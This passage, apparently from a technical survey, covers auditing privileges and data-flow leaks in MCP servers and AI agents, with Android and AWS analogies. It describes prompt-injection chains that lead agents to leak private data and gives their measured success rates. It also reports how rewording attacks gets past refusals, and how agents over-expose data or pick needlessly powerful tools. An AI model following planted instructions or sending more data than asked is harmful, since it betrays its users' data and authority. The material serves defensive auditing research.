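Subtraction requires a list of granted permissions, which many MCP servers don't have. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, point out that servers typically run directly on the user's computer, without the isolation that phones impose on apps. In July 2025 they published a measurement of what the code of 2,562 MCP applications does. They downloaded the source code through a directory called MCP Market and searched it for calls to sensitive APIs:

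| Resource | Typical operations | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | opening connections, looking up domain names | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | starting processes, running commands | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | opening, reading and writing files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | allocating memory, loading native libraries | 25 | 1% |

An application can appear in several rows. The system row is probably the most worrying, because it includes access to a shell.

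These counts show what the code can do ($C$), not what permissions it was granted. A weather server that contacts a weather service is among the 1,438 and may have no permission it doesn't need. The search found no file operations in 1,949 of the applications, though some of these may use files through other people's libraries, which the search skipped. If an application that doesn't use files runs under a developer's account, it may still have permission to open every file the developer can open. Felt and colleagues looked for this kind of excess in Android, but the table doesn't show it.

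The study also reports 1,837 API calls for applications with ten GitHub stars or fewer, far more than for better-known ones, and suggests that less closely reviewed code is riskier. But this figure is a total, not a rate, so it may only reflect that most MCP applications are little known.

A newer analysis, *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), covers 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers and reports findings for individual tools. This level of detail is more useful for deciding which tools to expose, because an agent often needs only a few of a server's tools.

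### Pattern matching and sandboxed runs

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that combines a code search with test runs. It first looks for keywords and patterns in Python code and tool descriptions, such as a call that starts a process. It can then run the server in a container and send the server's tools hostile arguments, including shell commands and file paths that lead out of the intended folder. During these tests, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records system calls, file access and network connections. mcp-sec-audit combines the evidence into a risk score and recommends restrictions, such as making a folder read-only.

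The evaluation used nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The pattern search flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it does not yet support. The sandboxed runs flagged all nine. This shows that running a server can reveal behaviour that a code search misses, but the experiment included no harmless servers, so it could not measure false alarms. Oddly, five of the seven JavaScript servers scored exactly 60.7, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. Perhaps the monitor was detecting something that all such servers do when they start.

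In another experiment, mcp-sec-audit flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues report a detection rate of 100%, but only for samples with explicit signs of a risky operation. An auditor doesn't know in advance which tools contain such signs, so 74.7% is the more relevant figure. Scanners that look mainly for suspicious descriptions can do much worse on other attacks. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the scanner mcp-scan flagged only 4 of 120 malicious servers generated for the study, and all 4 had poisoned tool descriptions.

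The mcp-sec-audit tool has no information about what a server is for, so the paper on it does not measure over-privilege in Felt and colleagues' sense, despite its title. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer checks a server that reads local financial reports, and the tool flags file reading as a high risk even though the server needs to read files to do its job. The accompanying advice to give the server access only to the folder it needs is more useful.

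### Servers on the public internet

Companies often cannot get the code of servers that others run. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested such servers from the outside. He gathered addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records and MCP directories, and sent each one the opening messages of an MCP session. In four rounds during July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers. He could run his full set of tests on 414 of them, with a program called Corvus. Thirteen of its 34 modules examine what a server declares about itself, and the other 21 send it requests, though he left out the ones that could overload a server. After checking the stronger findings by hand, he reported 68 vulnerabilities.

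One case involved a document-processing server whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any address. Padilla gave the tool an internal AWS address from which programs can obtain credentials. The response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to connect, although he retrieved no credentials. The fix restricted the tool to approved domains. The server needed to fetch web pages, but not from any address. An auditor who subtracts one list of tool names from another would miss this, so each permission in $P$ and $N$ should include the resources and argument values it covers.

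Padilla also found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth, though some of these required a fixed token or key instead. In one round, 106 of 464 servers exposed tools without requiring any credential; he did not report this count for the other rounds. Across all 640 servers, he counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands for anyone who asked. He identified them from their names and descriptions, which are sometimes wrong, and sent only harmless test commands.

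Subtracting the permissions a server needs from those it has been granted does not reveal missing authentication. A server built to run commands needs permission to run them, even if anyone on the internet can call it. In an audit graph, the problem is the edge from the outside world to the server.

The numbers may be inaccurate because Padilla did all the manual checking himself and has not yet measured how often each module is wrong. The results also don't apply to servers that run on users' own computers, which may be the majority. They go out of date quickly too. Of the 464 servers he confirmed on July 21, 193 were unreachable three days later.

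### One tool set and two tasks

A general-purpose agent's needs change with every request, and sometimes in the middle of one, whereas an Android app's needs change when its developer releases a new version. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but it has to change code to fix a failing build.

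A smaller version makes the sets easy to count. Suppose an assistant has four tools and can use each of them in two repositories, called `website` and `payroll`, which gives it eight permissions. It gets two kinds of request, and both concern the website:

| Permission | Summarise issues | Fix the build |
|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` in `website` | needed | not needed |
| `read_issue` in `website` | needed | not needed |
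| `read_file` in `website` | not needed | needed |
| `write_file` in `website` | not needed | needed |
| all four tools in `payroll` | not needed | not needed |

If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sets of permissions that the two tasks need, an audit of the assistant's work as a whole computes $P \setminus (N_1 \cup N_2)$. It finds the four permissions for `payroll`, which the owner should remove. Each task needs only two of the four remaining permissions, but the audit finds nothing more to remove because the assistant needs each of them for one task or the other. This leaves a leak. While the assistant summarises issues, it reads text that strangers may have written and also has permission to change the website's code. Someone who posts an issue might therefore be able to cause such a change.

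Comparing grants with logs could lead an auditor to remove permissions the assistant needs. If no build had failed in the past 90 days, `read_file` and `write_file` would appear unused, but removing them would leave the assistant unable to fix the next failure. An agent's choices also don't reliably show what it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

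Granting $N_1$ for a summary and $N_2$ for a repair would be better, but the model or the system around it must first work out which permissions a request needs. If the model decides after reading the issues, a stranger's text can influence the decision. If the system decides from the user's request alone, it may miss needs that emerge later, such as a faulty file in another repository. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a few permanent permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time. A component outside the model would issue these loans, make repeated loans harder to get and refuse dangerous combinations. They have illustrated the idea with a simulation but have not tested it with real agents.

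In the trade-fair assistant, whether a permission is needed depends on the task it is checked against. O, R and M have one tool each, and the company needs all three for its work as a whole, so an audit of the configuration finds no excess. But the employee had asked only for a summary of upcoming fairs, which requires no company documents. Without `read_files` for that request, O could not have opened the price list. If the employee had instead asked the assistant to send the price list to the organisers of suitable fairs, it would have needed all three tools, and the author of the web page could still have supplied the address.

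## Finding leaks that need several components

The trade-fair assistant's leak runs through three agents and needs no excess permission, so an auditor has to search the audit graph for routes from sources to sinks. Sources are where untrusted or private data enters, and sinks are where a tool has an effect or sends data out. The auditor marks both, finds the routes, discards those that a guard blocks and ranks the rest.

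Some routes carry influence, meaning that a party without a permission gets a party that holds it to act. Others carry data from a private store to a place where outsiders can read it. Android researchers built separate tools for these two problems, but the trade-fair attack involves both.

### Android apps that act for other apps

In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues looked for ways that one Android app could influence another. An app can make some of its components public so that other apps can send them messages. If the app also holds a sensitive permission, a message might cause it to use that permission for the sender. The researchers read the declarations of 872 apps and found that 320 (37%) had both notable permissions and an unprotected public component that could run in the background. These included 11 of the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2.

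The declarations do not show whether a message can trigger the permission. For the core apps, Felt and colleagues therefore disassembled the code, built call graphs and searched for paths from public components to protected API calls. They then wrote test cases for these paths and confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five apps. One of the apps was Settings. When a user pressed its button for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking, the app sent a message to another of its components, which made the change. That component accepted the same message from any app. The search could not follow callbacks or inherited methods, so it probably missed other paths.

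Grace and colleagues addressed both gaps a year later. Grace, Zhou and colleagues, in *Systematic Detection of Capability Leaks in Stock Android Smartphones* (2012), examined the preinstalled apps on eight phones with a tool called Woodpecker. It works in three steps:

1. **Find possible paths.** Woodpecker starts at each public entry point and follows the code towards protected calls. Where an app asks Android to run a function later, it adds the missing link. Where an object could belong to several classes, it includes all of them.
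2. **Discard impossible paths.** It simulates each path while keeping track of what values the variables could have. If a path requires contradictory values, no execution can follow it.
3. **Account for guards.** If the code checks that the caller may send text messages, Woodpecker sets a flag for that permission on the branch where the check succeeds. It does not report a later call that sends a text if the flag is set.

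A permission check guards a path only if it covers the permission needed at the sink. A tool that discarded every path containing any permission check would miss real leaks where the check is for a different permission. Similarly, in an agent, requiring the user's approval to open a file does not control where the agent sends the file's contents.

Of the 13 permissions that Grace and colleagues studied, 11 leaked on at least one phone, and one phone leaked eight. For text messages, Woodpecker reported more than 8,000 possible paths on each phone before pruning. After pruning, only the three HTC phones had any, with two, three and two paths, and manual checks confirmed all seven. The researchers did not measure how many leaks Woodpecker missed.

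On the Samsung Epic 4G, an app showed a confirmation screen before erasing the user's data. Once the user agreed, the app broadcast a message, and a component that received it erased the data. Any other app could send the same message and skip the screen. An auditor can check for this by deleting the guard (here, the confirmation screen) from the graph and searching again. If a route to the sink remains, the guard can be bypassed.

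Woodpecker also traces where a call's arguments come from. This helps rank leaks, because a caller that can choose the arguments has more power than one that can only trigger the call with fixed values. HTC's messaging service took both the phone number and the text from the caller, so a malicious app could send messages to premium numbers at the user's expense.

### Following private data

FlowDroid, published in 2014, uses taint analysis to trace how data moves within an Android app. It marks data as tainted at a source, such as the function that returns the phone's serial number, and follows it through the code. If tainted data reaches a sink, such as the function that sends a text message, FlowDroid reports a leak. Android apps have no single starting point, so FlowDroid generates an artificial one that covers the different orders in which Android may call an app's parts.

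According to *I know what leaked in your pocket* (2014), FlowDroid achieved 93% recall and 86% precision on DroidBench, a collection of small test apps with planted leaks. Recall is the share of real leaks that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. FlowDroid mainly analyses one component at a time. Running it on every component and joining all the resulting paths would produce many false alarms, because it would connect components that never exchange data. IccTA, published in 2015, was designed to follow data across the links between components.

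Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018), in *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, retested six such tools. DroidBench originally recorded little more than the number of leaks in each app, so a tool could appear correct by reporting the right number of wrong leaks. The researchers specified the source and sink of each expected leak and measured accuracy with

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

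which is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that finds no real leaks. The results depended heavily on the kind of test:

| Kind of test | FlowDroid | IccTA | Best of the six tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| Between components | 0.348 | 0.706 | 0.750 |
| Between apps | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.625 |
| Methods chosen by name at run time | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.333 |
| Code loaded at run time | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

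FlowDroid's designers had not promised that it would work between apps, but IccTA's had. Pauck and colleagues found that IccTA could identify the connection between two apps and the flows inside each one, but could not follow the result that a component returns to its caller. Missing this one kind of edge was enough to hide the inter-app leaks in the benchmark. An auditor who leaves R's replies to O out of the trade-fair graph will make the same mistake.

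The tools supported most of the features their designers promised, but were usually less accurate than advertised. The researchers could reproduce only one accuracy claim, FlowDroid's on a subset of DroidBench. DIALDroid, which scored best at finding leaks between apps, reached 0.625 on tests where its designers had reported 0.91.

The tools are harder to evaluate on real apps because nobody knows all the leaks in them. Pauck and colleagues listed 841,514 source-sink pairs in 30 real apps, and the six tools reported 1,007 of these as possible leaks. The researchers examined the 26 pairs that at least two tools had reported and confirmed 22 as leaks. They did not check the other 981, so the tools' precision on real apps remains unknown. FlowDroid found all 22 confirmed leaks and reported none of the four false ones, but it finished analysing only 18 of the 30 apps.

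Another way to check reported leaks is to try to exploit them. Li, Bartel and colleagues (2014) built a tool, PCLeaks, that reported 986 potential leaks in 185 of 2,000 apps. A companion program then wrote an attacking app for each report. The researchers ran some of these apps by hand and found that 75% of the reported leaks were exploitable.

### Two cloud permissions that add up to a third

In cloud accounts, a route can depend on holding two permissions at once. Suppose that Dana, a developer, may create and run functions on AWS Lambda. She may also assign them a role called `backup`, which AWS calls passing the role. The `backup` role can read every customer database, while Dana's own account can read none. She can nevertheless get the data:

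1. Dana writes a function that reads the databases and returns their contents.
2. She uses `lambda:CreateFunction` to create it and names `backup` as its role. AWS checks that she has `iam:PassRole` for `backup` and that the role's own policy lets Lambda use it.
3. She runs the function with `lambda:InvokeFunction`, and Lambda gives the code temporary credentials for `backup`.
4. The function reads the databases and sends Dana the result.

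The right to create functions would not give Dana access to the databases if she could assign only harmless roles, and the right to pass `backup` would be useless if she had nothing to pass it to. AWS requires `iam:PassRole` to stop people who can create functions from choosing any role they like, but this protection fails if an administrator grants that permission for all roles.

Graph tools turn such combinations into edges. Principal Mapper, an open-source tool from the security company NCC Group, represents each user and role in an AWS account as a node. It draws an edge from one to another if the first can obtain the second's rights. For Lambda, the condition is roughly

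$$\text{Dana} \to \text{backup} \iff \text{create} \land \text{run} \land \text{pass}(\text{backup}) \land \text{trust}(\text{backup}, \text{Lambda})$$

Other rules add edges for other methods, such as creating new access keys for someone else's account. Once the edges exist, an ordinary path search finds longer chains. If `backup` can create keys for an administrator, the graph contains the path Dana → `backup` → administrator, even though no policy mentions Dana and the administrator together.

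The search can find only methods that someone has written a rule for. Drawing an edge also requires working out what several policies allow together, including their wildcards and explicit denials. Some policy tools use logic solvers for this.

Coding agents can be in Dana's position too. OpenCode's Plan agent has no ordinary editing tool, but it can start a subagent that has one. An auditor could write a rule that draws an edge from any agent that can start a subagent to the permissions the subagent would receive.

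### Toxic flows and the lethal trifecta

In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), a research group at the security company Snyk, released a preview of toxic flow analysis, a path search for agents. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) explains that the software first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, with labels for how far to trust each tool, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The software then looks for sequences that would violate security and scores each one. It can use both configuration files and records of what agents did in operation.

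The main pattern it looks for is the "lethal trifecta", a phrase from the programmer Simon Willison. An agent has the trifecta if it reads untrusted content, can access private data and has a way to send data out. An attacker can then plant instructions in the content that tell the agent to collect the private data and send it to them. The GitHub attack described earlier had this form.

There is little evidence about how accurate the analysis is. The announcements from Invariant Labs and Snyk Labs give no rates of false alarms or missed flows, and no formula for the score. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025) called the technique promising but "still in its early stages". The preview is part of mcp-scan, the scanner that missed nearly all the malicious servers in the test described earlier. That result is weak evidence about toxic flow analysis, which looks for harmful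 combinations of tools, even when none of the tools is malicious.

An auditor can detect the trifecta by checking the full set of tools for the three labels, because adding a tool never removes a danger that the other tools already create. This takes far less work than considering every possible set of tools, which Invariant Labs argues is necessary because an agent can combine its tools freely. With 40 tools, there are $2^{40}$ sets, or about a trillion. Smaller sets become important when the auditor has to decide which tool to remove.

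The trifecta also covers only data disclosure. A support agent that reads strangers' e-mail and can issue refunds may pay the wrong person without opening any private file. A complete search therefore also needs to look for cases where untrusted content can influence any tool with a serious effect.

### More than a million combinations

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers to find out how common the parts of the trifecta are. They used a language model to search the tools' descriptions for three kinds of tool. Ingestion tools fetch text that outsiders may have written, private-data tools read files or personal records, and network tools send information out.

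Three people checked the model's labels. The labels had 85.5% precision and 98.0% recall when measured against their decisions. The reviewers saw the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

This stage flagged 5,666 tools. Zhao and colleagues then had an agent in the code editor Cursor use them, with planted data where possible, and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7% of all the tools examined) worked as the attack requires. The others are not necessarily harmless, because about 30% of the servers needed hard-to-obtain accounts with outside services and some did not run reliably.

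Most of the servers with confirmed tools offered only one kind. There were 121 with ingestion tools, 149 with private-data tools and 89 with network tools, while only two servers had all three kinds. An auditor who examined servers one at a time would therefore find two complete sets. Choosing one server from each of the three groups gives up to

$$121 \times 149 \times 89 = 1{,}604{,}581$$

combinations. Counting servers in every group to which they belong raises the total to about 1.9 million. No user installs all these servers, but even an agent with five tools of each kind has 125 combinations, too many for most people to investigate equally carefully. The search therefore has to rank them.

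Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution switched on. For nine of the chains they paired tools from different servers at random, and for the tenth they used a single Microsoft 365 server. Nine chains sent private data to the attacker at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The results for individual chains varied widely:

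| What the agent had to do | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Fetch a web page, read a local file, send it through Gmail | 8 of 10 |
| Read an e-mail, list earlier e-mails, send them on | 3 of 10 |
| Fetch a web page, query a database, create an issue in a project tracker | 1 of 10 |
| Scrape a web page, read a work plan, create a folder in a music collection | 0 of 10 |

The researchers suggest that attacks succeed more often when the tools are related, because the model can move more naturally from one to the next. Relatedness would be a useful criterion for ranking, but the study covered only ten chains and did not measure how related the tools were.

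Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues tested several models on the chain that ends in Gmail, using three styles of injected instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. An attacker who adapts the wording to a particular model might succeed more often. A ranking based on such results also becomes outdated when the company changes its model.

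### Searching the trade-fair assistant

The auditor of the trade-fair assistant starts by labelling its tools. A web request can carry information in the address it asks for, so `fetch_web` is both a source and a way out:

| Tool | Brings in untrusted text | Brings in private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_web` | yes | no | yes |
| `read_files` | no | yes | no |
| `send_email` | no | no | yes |

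The search looks for a route of influence from the page's author, W, to an agent that can open private files, followed by a route of data from those files to a way out. It finds two:

- **The e-mail route:** `fetch_web` → R → O → `read_files` → O → M → `send_email`
- **The web-address route:** `fetch_web` → R → O → `read_files` → O → R → `fetch_web`

No guard blocks either route. The e-mail route should rank higher because W can choose both the file and the recipient, one message can hold the whole price list, and the employee asked the assistant to send an e-mail. On the web-address route, O and R have to pass on the file's contents, first in a research task and then in a web address, and a long file would take several requests. Models may be less likely to do this, though W could describe it as a form that the company must fill in.

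Suppose the company installs the filter that lets `send_email` use only addresses the employee has typed. The auditor deletes the e-mail route to any other address, searches again and still finds the web-address route. A list of approved websites might not help, because W's page could be on a site that R needs for its research. The company could instead stop O from sending R any more tasks once O has opened a file in that conversation. This would block the route, but employees could no longer ask the assistant to research something mentioned in a company document.

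A search over a graph that records only which agents can communicate would miss this second guard, because the edge O → R still exists at the start of every conversation. The graph also has to record the order of events, for example by splitting O into two nodes, one for before it opens a file and one for after, and giving only the first an edge to R.

### When a model can connect any two tools

A sceptic might argue that path search is pointless for agents because it would flag everything. Woodpecker could discard thousands of paths because an app's code determines which operations can follow which. No such code limits a model's next step, and any text the model reads might influence the arguments of any tool it can call. If one agent has a source, a store of private data and a sink, every combination of them is therefore a possible flow.

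This is largely correct for a single agent that keeps everything in one context. The graph shows little that wasn't already clear from the tools' labels. The warning may be true, but it doesn't help the company choose what to fix.

The objection is weaker when ordinary code separates parts of the system. For example, the search can take into account the filter between R and O, which passes on only dates and country codes. Restricting a tool's arguments also helps. A tool that accepts only a rating from one to five cannot send out a price list in one call, although many calls could send one piece by piece. Not every agent program has the necessary tools, either. AgentFlow reported risks in only 238 of 5,399 programs.

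Ranking can also make a long list of routes manageable, but a low rank doesn't justify deleting a route. The chain that ended in a music collection failed in all ten attempts, but even a chain with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. An attacker may also get more than ten attempts.

### Safe parts that are unsafe together

A company with too many warnings might prefer to approve each agent separately and then combine the approved ones. In March 2026, Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that this does not guarantee a safe system. The proof uses rules of the form $S \to T$, which mean that when everything in $S$ is present, everything in $T$ becomes available. Starting from a set $A$, one applies the rules until nothing new appears, and the result is the closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$. If $F$ is the set of forbidden outcomes, $A$ is safe when

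$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing$$

The proof needs only three items and one rule, $\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$, where $f$ is forbidden. The sets $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ are each safe because the rule requires both items, but their union produces $f$. In Dana's case, $u_1$ could be the right to create and run functions, $u_2$ the right to pass `backup`, and $f$ access to the databases.

Suppose an edge from $u$ to $v$ in a graph means that $u$ alone is enough to obtain $v$. Every path then starts from a single item, so anything reachable from two sets together is already reachable from one of them. An auditor who uses such a graph will therefore miss dangers that require two things at once.

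Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. A graph can also represent them with an extra node for "both $u_1$ and $u_2$". Principal Mapper avoids the problem by checking all the conditions before it draws an edge, and a search for the trifecta does so by requiring all three labels together. The theorem is therefore an argument against approving components separately and against using graphs with only single-cause edges, but not against path search in general.

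Spera also looked at 900 records of tool use from two public collections and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. Checks on two further collections were still pending. Most of these steps reflect ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight search and a hotel search before comparing prices for a trip. The percentage therefore indicates how often a graph with single-cause edges misrepresents a task, rather than how often approved agents combine into a leak.

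A program can compute the closure in time proportional to the total size of the rules. For each rule, it counts how many required items are missing, subtracts one when an item becomes available, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero.

For the trade-fair assistant, `fetch_web` provides untrusted text and a way out, `read_files` provides private data, and `send_email` provides a way out. A final rule says that untrusted text, private data and a way out together make a leak possible. Assuming that the agents in each group can exchange text, the closure gives:

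| Agents | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out | Leak possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O and M | no | yes | yes | no |
| R and M | yes | no | yes | no |
| O and R | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The company might first build O and M, and an auditor could correctly approve them. R would also pass a review on its own because it has no private data. But adding R to the approved system creates the leak, so the company should recompute the closure for the whole system whenever it adds an agent or a tool.

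O and R form a minimal unsafe set, meaning that removing either one makes the set safe. An auditor can check whether a given set is minimal by computing its closure, then computing it again with each member left out in turn. This test is fast even for large systems, so Spera's claim that the problem is coNP-complete cannot be right unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long, because a system may have exponentially many.

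Wrong labels can do more damage than a slow algorithm. If the auditor had marked `fetch_web` only as a source, the closure would have shown a leak for the three agents together but not for O and R alone. The company might then have removed M, losing its e-mail assistant while the web-address route stayed open.

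## Testing suspected leaks by running the agent

The path search found two routes by which W could obtain the trade-fair company's price list, but neither has been confirmed. The models may never take either route, or a check that the auditor overlooked may block it. To find out, the auditor has to run the assistant, preferably in a copy where a leak would do no harm.

### How often an agent follows a path

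*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a suspected path when someone asks them to. It extracted 2,388 chains of tools from 20 popular open-source agents. Each chain ends in a dangerous operation, such as running a command. For a sample of 200 chains, a language model wrote requests meant to lead the agent through the tools in order. The agents followed the whole chain in only 27% of runs. Sometimes a file that a later tool needed did not exist, and sometimes the agent passed on the wrong value or chose a different tool. A manual check confirmed 183 of the 200 chains, so false paths were not the main cause of the failures.

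When a run fails, ChainFuzzer compares its record with the intended chain and has a model repair the request, for example by adding a step that creates a missing file. After these repairs, the agents followed the chain in 95% of runs. A successful run with a repaired request shows that the agent can follow the chain, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

With such requests, ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. In 140 cases the harmful text came from outside content, such as a web page, and in the other 225, from the user. A malicious user is a serious problem if the agent runs on somebody else's server, but a developer who gets an agent to run a command on their own laptop usually gains no new authority.

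An auditor who tries only one wording of an attack may mistake the model's refusal for a guard that blocks it. Wu and colleagues tested 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities five times each with the same input, which succeeded in 18% of trials. When they used five differently worded inputs instead, 89% succeeded.

Guards in ordinary code can be much firmer, but a static search may not recognise them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* with a fuzzer called AgentFuzz. A fuzzer runs software on many varied inputs to make it fail. AgentFuzz starts from a dangerous operation in the code and traces the calls that lead to it. A language model then writes a prompt based on the names of the functions in those calls. AgentFuzz runs the agent, scores how close the run came to the operation, and changes the most promising prompts. Once a prompt reaches the operation,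 it inserts a harmless probe and checks whether the probe gets there too.

AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of 20 agents, with no false reports. LLMSmith, a static tool that Liu and colleagues ran on the same agents, reported 10 real vulnerabilities and 332 false ones. In many of the false reports, users could not control the value that reached the operation, or a check in the code limited it to safe values.

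Liu and colleagues also examined 83 code locations that AgentFuzz had classified as safe. Users had no control over 78 of them, and strict checks protected four. The last was vulnerable, but only to an attack that stored text in one message and used it in the next, and AgentFuzz tests only single prompts. If that rate held for all the locations classified as safe, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerable ones, though one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

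### Sending more than the user asked for

Running a stranger's code is almost always wrong, so a test can look for that event alone. Whether an e-mail is a leak depends on what it contains and what the user wanted to send. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, study what they call data over-exposure, in which an agent working on an ordinary request sends a third party more than the request calls for. No attacker needs to be involved. Their tool works in four steps:

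1. **Match types.** AgentRaft compares what each tool returns with what every other tool accepts. It keeps a pair if the types are the same, if one contains the other, or if the program can convert one into the other.
2. **Validate the pairs.** Many tools accept any text, so some of these pairs make no sense, such as a tool that reads e-mail followed by one that reads files. A language model checks the tools' descriptions and discards pairs in which the second tool has no use for the first one's output.
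3. **Write prompts from paths.** AgentRaft finds every route without loops from a tool that retrieves the user's data to one that sends data to a third party. It decides which fields of a test record the user wants to send, and a language model writes natural requests for those fields.
4. **Inspect what reaches the recipient.** AgentRaft records the data at the first tool, at any tools in between and in the final message. A language model identifies fields that the agent has reworded or combined.

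Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

where $D_{total}$ is everything the first tool retrieved and $D_{trans}$ is the part of it that reached the recipient. $D_{int}$ is what the user explicitly wanted to send, and $D_{nec}$ is anything else that the task cannot do without.

In their example, a payment record has four fields: the date, the amount, the card number and the card's security code (CVV). The user asks the agent to e-mail the date and amount to an outside auditor, and the agent sends the whole record. The auditor needs nothing further, so $D_{nec}$ is empty and

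$$D_{OE} = \{\text{date, amount, card, CVV}\} \setminus \{\text{date, amount}\} = \{\text{card, CVV}\}$$

The intersection with $D_{total}$ changes nothing here. Suppose the user had instead asked for a refund through an outside payment service that needs the card number. The number would belong to $D_{nec}$ even if the user hadn't mentioned it, and only the CVV would count as over-exposed.

The formula uses the user's intentions to decide which data may be sent, but an authority leak depends on what whoever granted the permissions intended. If an employee asks the trade-fair assistant to send the price list to a competitor, the list belongs to $D_{int}$ and AgentRaft does not flag the transfer, even if the company forbids sending it. An auditor could fix this by including in $D_{int}$ only data that the company allows the employee to send.

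### How common over-exposure is

Lin and colleagues first tested AgentRaft on four agents they had built that used simulated versions of real MCP tools. AgentRaft reported over-exposure on 319 of 474 routes. People confirmed 295 of these reports, for a precision of 92.48%.

Lin and colleagues also measured how quickly different methods could find the 76 confirmed routes in the agent designed for office work. AgentRaft found 75 of them (98.68%) with 150 prompts. Prompts that a language model wrote without the graph found under 20%, even after 300. All 76 routes came from AgentRaft's own earlier results, so the comparison shows that the graph saves a lot of work but does not measure how many routes AgentRaft never finds. They report no overall recall because nobody has a complete list of routes.

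The next tests covered five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. Each test consisted of up to five successful runs of one agent on one route, and counted as over-exposure if any run sent too much. Over-exposure occurred in 759 of 2,337 tests (32.48%) and in 2,896 of 11,009 individual runs (26%).

Only a third of the tests were positive, and those averaged nearly four runs with over-exposure each. If every run had the same 26% chance of over-exposure, about three quarters of the tests would have been positive. Over-exposure is therefore concentrated in particular combinations of agent and route. For this kind of leak, an auditor with a limited budget will probably learn more from trying more routes than from repeating the same one.

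All five agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but their rates per run ranged from 12% for Claude Code to 34% for Codex, so the surrounding software evidently affects how much data the model passes on. The rates might be quite different with the models people normally use in these products.

### Letting several models judge necessity

To decide what belongs to $D_{nec}$, AgentRaft asks three language models whether leaving out a field would prevent the agent from fulfilling the request. The majority decides. Lin and colleagues compared this vote with each model's own judgments on 100 prompts for the office agent:

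| Judge | False alarms among 95 necessary fields | Misses among 168 over-exposed fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 19 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 22 | 16 |
| Majority of the three | 4 | 3 |

Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes, and on these prompts they seldom made the same one. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have raised about five false alarms and missed about six fields, which is slightly worse than the actual result.

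Three judge models with similar training might make the same wrong guess more often on harder questions, such as whether an outside auditor needs the customer's name as well as the amount. The vote would then make a shared error look reliable. One of the judges also comes from the same developer as the model under test. Where the company can list the fields a recipient may have, an ordinary program can check the message against that list, and no vote is needed.

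### Tests that take the guards into account

AgentRaft's requests come from honest users, and it plants no instructions in the data. It might catch O attaching too many files to an e-mail, but it would not test whether W can influence O. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests for such influence.

AgentLens draws a graph of an agent's components with edges for calls, data flow and control flow. It then marks possible weaknesses, which it takes from public vulnerability reports and from a scan of the source code by Claude Code. It also records each guard, including which component the guard protects and the exact rule it applies. The tool searches for paths from places where outside text can enter to security-critical operations, and it removes near-duplicates. If there are too many paths to test, it ranks them by

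$$\text{priority} = 0.7\,\hat{V} - 0.3\,\hat{L}$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the total severity of the weaknesses on the path and $\hat{L}$ is the path's length, each divided by the highest value among the paths. Long paths rank lower because more can go wrong along the way.

For each path, a language model writes a test input that accounts for the known guards, then a scenario of up to five turns that leads to it through an ordinary task. Some operations become available only after earlier work, so a single message may never reach them. Lv and colleagues defined in advance what counts as a violation for each type of vulnerability. AgentLens checks the run for that violation, and security experts review the result.

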